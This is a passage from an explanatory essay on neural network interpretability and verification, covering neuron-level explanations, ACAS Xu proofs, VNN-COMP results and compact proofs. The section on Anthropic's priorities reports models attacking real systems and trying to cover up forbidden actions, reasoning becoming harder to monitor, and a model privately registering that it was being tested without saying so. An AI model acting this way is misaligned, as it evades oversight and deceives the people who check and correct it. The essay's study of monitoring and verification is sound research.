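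Some networks do look harder to read. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that single neurons give a less complete and less understandable explanation of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, than combinations of neurons do. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so its design may be part of the reason, as Cammarata found for InceptionV1.

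### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* reports that Nanda, of Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Chris Potts of Stanford described the essay as little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Cammarata has since said that some people took the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

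Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in one model, so inneratom-ai replicated the work on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons for every token. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

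| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models need more neurons per token in every model family, but the rate of increase varies a lot. Going by nominal sizes, a model with ten times the weights needs about 4.5 times as many neurons per token in Gemma 3, but less than twice as many in Granite. For someone trying to read the network, the number of neurons matters more than the share.

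The replication also found reasons to discount part of the original result. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts the router picks, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. If the rule ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same experts, so each neuron receives only a narrow range of text. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

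All these measurements also depend on the text the researchers used. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the point of reading a network is to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on stranger material: patterns that the model has to pick up within the prompt, nonsense text, system prompts, and prompts designed to break a model's safety training. The post also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

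Goodfire's agent-written texts are a partial answer, because they made neurons fire more strongly than any passage in the collection. But the agents wrote those texts to fit the descriptions, so their success confirms only that a description names something that fires the neuron. Something quite different might also fire it, which is the possibility that matters for hidden failures.

### Why readable parts do not yet make a readable program

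Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be about right because they measure different things. It can be clear what a single neuron does even when nobody knows how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

The XOR network from the first section has this problem with only two neurons. Changing its −2 to −1 turns it into OR, although both neurons still do what they did before. So even with a complete and correct list of what the neurons do, a reader also needs the connections to work out what the network does.

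A large model has far too many connections to read one by one. The largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 neurons for each token. Reading them at one per second would take 79 hours, and they form about 41 billion pairs. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces which neurons affect a given output, which often makes the explanation of one answer manageable. But that explanation covers only one prompt, and a readable program has to cover prompts that nobody has tried. A list of neuron descriptions also leaves out the transformer's attention layers.

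The parts of a network that nobody understands are another gap. If 2% to 4% of the neurons in a network of 1.3 million were unexplained, that would be 26,000 to 52,000 neurons. A rarely used behaviour could depend on them, or on the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues set to zero. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, and as the previous section showed, a failure that occurs once in a million inputs barely changes an average.

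Editing a network is also hard. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong, as in the Paris example, usually takes changes to many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can at least see what kind of thing each one contributes. Training networks with few connections from the start might make editing easier.

Partial understanding of a network is still useful. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through extra training. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge and found that most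 appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, a difference that tests of the model's answers could easily miss. None of this requires a full account of the network, which is probably why the large laboratories have moved towards this kind of work.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the first to change its approach. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems they could work on directly, using experiments to measure their progress.

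Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued the more ambitious aim of breaking a model down into interpretable components and describing how these produce its behaviour, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to reach. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

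Lindsey also gives reasons largely unrelated to how readable neurons are. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such a case, the team needs to find out quickly what the model was representing internally when it acted.

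One of the newer tools translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe a set of activations and the other to rebuild the activations from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

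A text like this is easier to read than a list of neurons, but it describes a state at one moment, not the mechanism that produced it. Training rewards descriptions for letting the second copy rebuild the activations, not directly for being true, so a description could in principle contain errors that the second copy has learned to work around. The method also relies on two more language models that nobody can read, the sort of dependence Filan wanted to avoid. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that turn activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

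## Proving properties of the network itself

Proving something about a network doesn't require understanding what its neurons respond to. A program can calculate from the weights which outputs are possible.

For the XOR network on bits, the four-row table is already a proof. But if a and b can be any numbers between 0 and 1, like the noisy voltages mentioned earlier, a table can't list every input. A verifier (a program that looks for proofs) has to work with whole ranges of inputs instead. It is given an input region, here all a and b between 0 and 1, and a property, here that the output y also lies between 0 and 1. It then tries to prove the property for the whole region or find a counterexample, an input in the region that violates it.

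### Bounding the output

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take. The network is

y = max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)

The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, so the first neuron's output does too. The second neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU gives an output between 0 and 1. The result y is the first output minus twice the second, so it lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. A y of −2 is impossible, because the first neuron outputs 0 only when a + b = 0 and the second outputs 1 only when a + b = 2.

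To rule out such impossible combinations, a verifier can keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Write s for a + b. The first neuron never receives a negative number, so its output is exactly s. The second neuron receives x = s − 1, which can be negative or positive, so it is undecided: ReLU might turn x into zero or leave it alone. No single linear formula gives its output r over the whole range, but straight lines can enclose it. If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

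r ≥ 0

r ≥ x

r ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The last line joins the two ends of ReLU's bent graph. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so r is at most (x + 1)/2, which is s/2. Therefore y = s − 2r is at least s − s = 0, which proves half of the property.

For the other half, r ≥ 0 gives y ≤ s, and r ≥ x gives y ≤ s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. Either formula alone allows y to reach 2, but the average of s and 2 − s is always 1, so y can't exceed 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the general version. Any line r ≥ αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and a verifier can search for the α that gives the tightest result. Averaging corresponds to α = ½. The search can use the same kind of gradient method that trains networks, and the bound is correct whichever α in that range it finds.

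In larger networks these bounds are often still too loose. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, one for each thing the undecided neuron might do. In the XOR network the split is at a + b = 1:

| Case | Second neuron's output | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| s from 0 to 1 | 0 | s | 0 to 1 |
| s from 1 to 2 | s − 1 | s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s | 0 to 1 |

Neither case has an undecided neuron left, so the calculation is exact. Splitting would not have been enough with plain intervals, because they still treat the two neurons as independent and so give −1 to 2 in the lower row.

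Other methods trade precision against speed differently. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers zonotopes, which are like boxes that can slant and so preserve some of the links between values, and polyhedra, which are more general shapes. With any of these methods, a property holds if the bounds prove it. If they don't, it may still hold, and the verifier has to split further or look for a counterexample.

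### Why the cost can double with every neuron

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Ten of them give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. This means that a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Their proof turns a known hard problem into a network. Take a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r", where each letter is 0 or 1, and ask whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. One neuron is enough to check each condition:

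1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

The network computes a value for each condition, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and adds up these values. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The verifier must then determine whether the output can reach the number of conditions, which would mean they can all hold at once. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore solve any such list of conditions quickly too.

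Checking a counterexample is easy because it only requires running the network on it once. Proving that none exists may require ruling out an enormous number of cases.

Practical problems are often much easier than this worst case. Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch. For example, to find an input for which the XOR network outputs 0.5, it could start from a = b = 0 and set y to 0.5. The first neuron then has to output 0.5, which requires a + b to be 0.5, so Reluplex raises a to 0.5. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so the search ends without splitting on any neuron. Reluplex split on a neuron only after repairing it five times. In the team's experiments, splitting on about 10% of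 the neurons often settled all the others.

### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The team tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* explains that the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, makes its decisions with large numeric lookup tables. The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for anyone to read in full, but an engineer can look up the advice for a given situation and change it.

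Certified aircraft hardware has little memory, so developers approximated the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score.

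The compression made the system fit, but it replaced entries that people could look up with weights that they couldn't read. Earlier certification work on such systems had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule from the section on metrics, even a perfect record in that many tests leaves open a failure rate of two in a million. The team therefore checked ten properties with Reluplex, including these:

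| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved | 11 hours |
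| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Two of these properties turned out to be false. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score. The developers decided that this was acceptable, so the property was too strict. The counterexample to the property in the last row, however, revealed a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy. The developers could compare the network with the table, but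 most trained networks have no such original.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. ACAS Xu is now a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved the property in 139 problems and found a counterexample in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 problems, which appear to be the property in the top row of the table applied to all 45 networks. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network it could handle. Some of the difference is due to better hardware.

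Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, so even a complete set would not show that aircraft never collide. In flight, following the advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next inputs. The advice also determines which of the 45 networks is used next. Sheikhi and Bak note in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) that researchers usually check the network on its own, and they propose a benchmark that includes the aircraft's motion.

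### Certified robustness

The ACAS Xu properties are statements about distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write a similar formula that defines which combinations of pixels show a cat, so researchers usually prove a more modest property of image classifiers, called local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given image if changing each pixel value by at most ε never changes its answer. Robustness is called certified when a verifier has proved it.

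In the XOR network, the safe distance varies between inputs. An output above 0.5 counts as a 1, and both inputs stay between 0 and 1. If a starts at 0 and b at 1, moving each by up to ε leaves y at 1 − ε or more, so the answer is safe for any ε below 0.5. If both start at 1, y can rise from 0 to 2ε, and the answer is safe only for ε below 0.25.

Katz and colleagues found similar variation in one ACAS Xu network. They tested five arbitrary inputs. At one, the advice could change within a distance of 0.05, while at another it stayed the same even at 0.1. The proof for 0.1 took four hours and the proof for 0.01 took six seconds, because a wider region leaves more neurons undecided. They also tried to prove robustness at every input at once, which requires two copies of the network side by side, one for each of two nearby inputs. This worked only on small networks.

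For image classifiers, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the answer is robust. The following figures from VNN-COMP 2026 are for networks trained specifically to score well on this measure. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. A change of 2/255 is two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

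| Data and allowed change per pixel value | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Making a classifier robust to barely visible changes in an image greatly reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. Classifiers trained without this constraint label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

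The computation that verification requires can also distort comparisons between networks. The wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but the verifier reached no result for 14.3% of its images. Its true figure could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, against 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network, so the wide one might be more robust.

Certified accuracy is an average over test images, so a user who wants a guarantee for a new photograph has to run the verifier on it.

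### What the tools can handle in 2026

The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds and case splitting described above and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

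| Benchmark | Weights per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

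VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition. Kimi K3, the language model from the first section, has about 20,000 times as many weights. But a network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The VGGNet16 problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values of one image, and a small enough change leaves most neurons decided in a network of any size. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights as VGGNet16, yet the tool failed on more than a third of the vision transformer problems.

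The 94% doesn't measure the share of practical questions that verifiers can answer, because participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the designers of several benchmarks removed problems that were too easy or adapted their networks to suit the tools.

The reliability of the proofs depends on the tools' code. The organisers check each counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. They can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or if they already know the answer. One benchmark therefore turns logic problems with known answers into networks, much as Katz and colleagues' proof does, and another contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the main track, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one. Proofs that other software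 can check are a longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, so most current results don't meet the standard of a proof assistant.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, makes this more pressing because its developers built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They took two months, and the tool scored within 3% of the winner in the main track without a recorded error. Some of the programs people rely on to check networks are now partly written by a network. Checkable proofs would remove most of this worry, because nobody would have to trust the program that found them.

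Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds after every operation. If an output is very close to the boundary between two answers, different machines can give different answers. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues said their safeguards did not guarantee a correct result. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

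### Transformers

Language models are harder to verify than the networks above, partly because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose that q and k each lie between 0 and 1. The best flat bounds on their product are

qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k

qk ≥ 0 and qk ≥ q + k − 1

If both factors are 0.5, their product is 0.25, but these bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero removes this kind of error, because the function is a straight line on each side, but a product stays curved on every smaller range. Each time the verifier halves both factors' ranges, the largest gap between the bounds shrinks to a quarter of its size but never reaches zero.

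The looseness also compounds from layer to layer. If each layer widened the bounds by an extra factor of 1.5, they would be about 11 times too wide after six layers and about 4 × 10¹⁷ times too wide after 100.

Liu and colleagues found a way to tighten the bounds on products. The smaller of two upper bounds equals one of them minus a ReLU of their difference, so the search for the best α works here too. They tested this on transformers with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a small four-layer language model, all trained to judge whether a review is positive. They asked how far the vector representing one word could move without changing the verdict. In some cases with six layers, their method proved robustness to a change 3.6 times as large as the previous best method could. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes other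 bounds for the same products. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as being at "a very early stage".

A guarantee about a small region around a word's vector covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside that region. It does not protect against someone rewriting the whole sentence.

For vision transformers, the winner's 123 proofs out of 200 problems is a safer figure than the 200 proofs reported by a tool called ACT. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. On this one, a wrong claim of proof would probably go unnoticed, because the designers had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample.

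Some work has reached the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the most likely next token stays the same when the vectors representing a prompt change very slightly. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the prompts at a distance of 0.002, but some certificates in the experiments were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no errors. Even if those checks were independent, the 3/n rule would still allow an error rate of up to about 0.7%, so a safety factor justified by such checks gives good evidence but not a proof.

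*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses exact arithmetic on a circuit from a GPT-2-sized model, but only for an explicit list of prompts. This approach first requires an explanation of the mechanism.

Larger models also run into memory limits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard tools need all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single GPU. Their method splits the work across several GPUs, which helps with size but doesn't make the bounds tighter.

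An alternative is to verify a small network that works alongside a language model. One VNN-COMP benchmark, safeNLP, contains classifiers that could act as filters for a chatbot, for example by recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLU neurons classifies them. The designers generated variants of a sentence by changing letters, changing words or rephrasing it, then found the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contained all the variants. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

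Two tools solved all 1,080 of these problems. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such changes. A failure may not matter in practice, since a box also contains points that correspond to no sentence. Even where the property holds, a new paraphrase can fall outside the box. The proof covers only the small classifier, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

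### What the proofs cover

Most of these proofs concern either small changes to one particular input or small networks with few inputs. The number of inputs matters because a verifier can also split the input region into boxes and check them one at a time. With five inputs, cutting each range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, so a verifier can sometimes cover everything a simple controller might receive. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, three tools settled all 12 problems about safety certificates for control systems with two to six inputs, and those properties had to hold over the entire range of states the designers allowed. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and even halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, which is too many to check.

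A chatbot's inputs are much harder to cover. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible messages of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and very few are small variations on one that somebody has already checked. The developer would also have to state the property to be proved, and it isn't clear that anyone could do that for "harmless".

A proof of the wrong property can be of very little use. *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?* (2018) describes using a logic solver, the kind of tool that can check networks, to choose a network's weights. After seven days, the solver had found weights that were guaranteed to classify all 100 training images of handwritten digits correctly. The network classified 15% of new images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

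Verification also leaves a network as unreadable as before. When Reluplex found the faulty advice in ACAS Xu, the developers couldn't look up the wrong entry and correct it, as they could have in the table, so they planned to retrain the network. Retraining can change any of the weights, so a verifier would have to redo every earlier proof about that network. The proofs explain little about how the network works. Reluplex made 1.5 million case splits for the first ACAS Xu property, and an engineer who read them all would learn that the score stays below the limit, but not how the network decides which way to turn.

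## Using an understanding of the mechanism to shorten proofs

The verifiers in the previous section use a network's layout and weights, without any account of how the network does its task. This is one reason they may have to split a problem into millions of cases. Someone who knew the mechanism might see that most of those cases are alike. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method. Researchers first work out how a network does its task, then use the explanation to write a program that reads the weights and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

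The proof consists of a mathematical argument and a record of a computation. The argument shows that a program computes a valid lower bound on a network's accuracy, whatever the network's weights are. The record comes from running that program on one network. It is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the amount of computation. A mistaken explanation of the network can make the bound too low to be useful, but it can't make the bound false, because the argument holds for all weights.

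Two ways to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy require no explanation of how the model works. A program that always reports 0% is correct and instant, while one that tries every input finds the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A better explanation of the model should give a higher bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound for less.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

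Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and each number is from 0 to 63, so the input [17, 50, 3, 49] should give 50. Each transformer has one attention layer, no neurons and 8,320 weights. The team trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and the trained models had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Four numbers give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running a network on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations, and the team found this feasible for at most four numbers. Each additional number multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so 20 numbers would give about 10³⁶.

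The network divides its attention among the numbers in the input, giving each number, on average, 3.44 times as much as the number one below it. It then copies the numbers into its output scores in proportion to the attention they get, and the number with the highest score is the answer. For [17, 50, 3, 49], 50 gets about 77% of the attention, 49 gets about 23%, and the other two get practically nothing. The hardest inputs contain several copies of a close rival. In [49, 50, 49, 49], 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s together get about 47%, so 50 would win only narrowly if the copying were exact.

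The researchers could check most of this on tables calculated from the weights. One table lists the attention from each possible last number to every other number, because the network gives its answer at the last position. The strongest pattern in this table is about 620 times as strong as the next, and in it the attention a number receives depends only on that number's size. A second table shows what the network copies. Its largest entries are where they should be, except in the rows for about the seven smallest numbers. The order of the inputs hardly matters.

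Knowing how the network divides into these parts allows a much shorter proof. For a given largest number and last number, the effects of the remaining numbers combine roughly like a weighted average, so if a mixture of 17s and 3s could cause a wrong answer, all 17s or all 3s could too. The program therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 such combinations, each with a few possible counts of copies. The program looks up the values in the tables instead of running the network, and assumes the worst about the order. This check needs about four million times less computation than trying every input and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

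To shorten the proofs further, the program has to use the pattern in the attention table. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that the program can make one worst-case assumption about all of them instead of checking each one. Gross and colleagues built 100 variants of this kind, for 102 strategies in total.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Values the explanation leaves open |
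|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The averaging trick deals with a problem that also affected interval bounds on the XOR network. Suppose that two effects, f and g, depend on the same number and always add up to 10: when f is 0, g is 10, and the other way round. A program that finds the minimum of each separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. If g depends mainly on the shared number, the program can average g over everything else, call the result ḡ, and move it across:

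minimum of (f + g) ≥ minimum of (f + ḡ) + minimum of (g − ḡ)

Here that gives 10 + 0 = 10. The program can only benefit from this if somebody knows which effects barely vary, and they learn that from the explanation. It doubled the guaranteed accuracy without noticeably increasing computation.

These results support the idea that understanding shortens proofs. There is also some evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. Among proofs of the same kind, networks in which the single attention pattern was more dominant tended to have higher bounds. But Gross and colleagues could not find a way to check the copying table with little compute, and they say that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

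### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention table is the product of several weight matrices, each made up of a main pattern plus a small remainder in which nobody has found any structure. Replacing the finished table with its main pattern causes only a small error. But to save computation, the program has to simplify the matrices before multiplying them, and then assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

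A calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that each layer has 1,024 values, that each value is a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before, and that every weight is either 1/32 or −1/32. Each value in the first layer has an unexplained error of size ε. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum typically has size

√1,024 · ε/32 = ε

If they all push in the same direction, the sum is

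1,024 · ε/32 = 32ε

After three such layers, the typical error is still about ε, but a program that assumes the worst case at every layer can only guarantee an error below 32³ε, or about 33,000ε.

Multiplying the matrices out would give the true error, but the short proof was meant to avoid that computation. With ReLU neurons between the matrices, it isn't possible to multiply them out in advance. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors fail to build up. If so, better interpretability tools won't solve the problem, because there would be no such reason to find.

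### Proofs for networks with neurons

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Their networks add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but had checked the step in between only by trying all the inputs. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates the area under the curve, which is an integral:

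∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The variable φ runs over a full circle, and each neuron has its own value of φ. The right-hand side is largest when c = a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can depart from each rectangle. A program can therefore bound the total error from the rectangles' widths and positions without trying any inputs. For the main network, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct result, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Much of the gap exists because the program adds up the worst-case error for every rectangle, but the actual errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues knew about this cancellation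 but had no efficient way to calculate it.

Proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine permutations. The network is given two reorderings of five objects, out of 120 possible, and has to find the single reordering that has the same effect as applying them in succession. Two earlier teams had proposed mechanisms for such networks, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call mutually inconsistent.

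Wu and colleagues turned one of these explanations into a program that computes a bound, but it could guarantee only 0% accuracy for all 100 networks they had trained. They then found more structure, including a symmetry that makes an idealised version of the network treat every pair of inputs alike, so one run is enough to check that version. The program then measures how far the real network can differ from the idealised one. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must be right too.

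This program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs, and the advantage should grow with the number of permutations. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. The team inspected these and found that many did not fit the explanation, for example because some of the neurons needed for the symmetry were missing, so the failed proofs had revealed gaps in the researchers' understanding.

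More common tests of explanations, which alter parts of a network and observe the effect, were less informative here because they gave results in the same direction even for a network to which the older explanation could not apply. Still, a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues say the older account contains real observations, and that their program for it may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

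Complete explanations are rare even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights from the Alignment Research Center, which funded the Max-of-K work. The largest one that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into a 432-weight network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but identified what only 5 of its 16 neurons do. One of these keeps track of roughly the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and nobody has dealt with the errors in the approximations. The researchers also built a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, but this didn't tell them how the trained network does it.

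### Replacing the proof with an estimate

In the example with 1,024 values, the errors stayed small because their signs were unrelated. We can assume this in an estimate but not in a proof. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for such estimates as a possible way around structureless errors.

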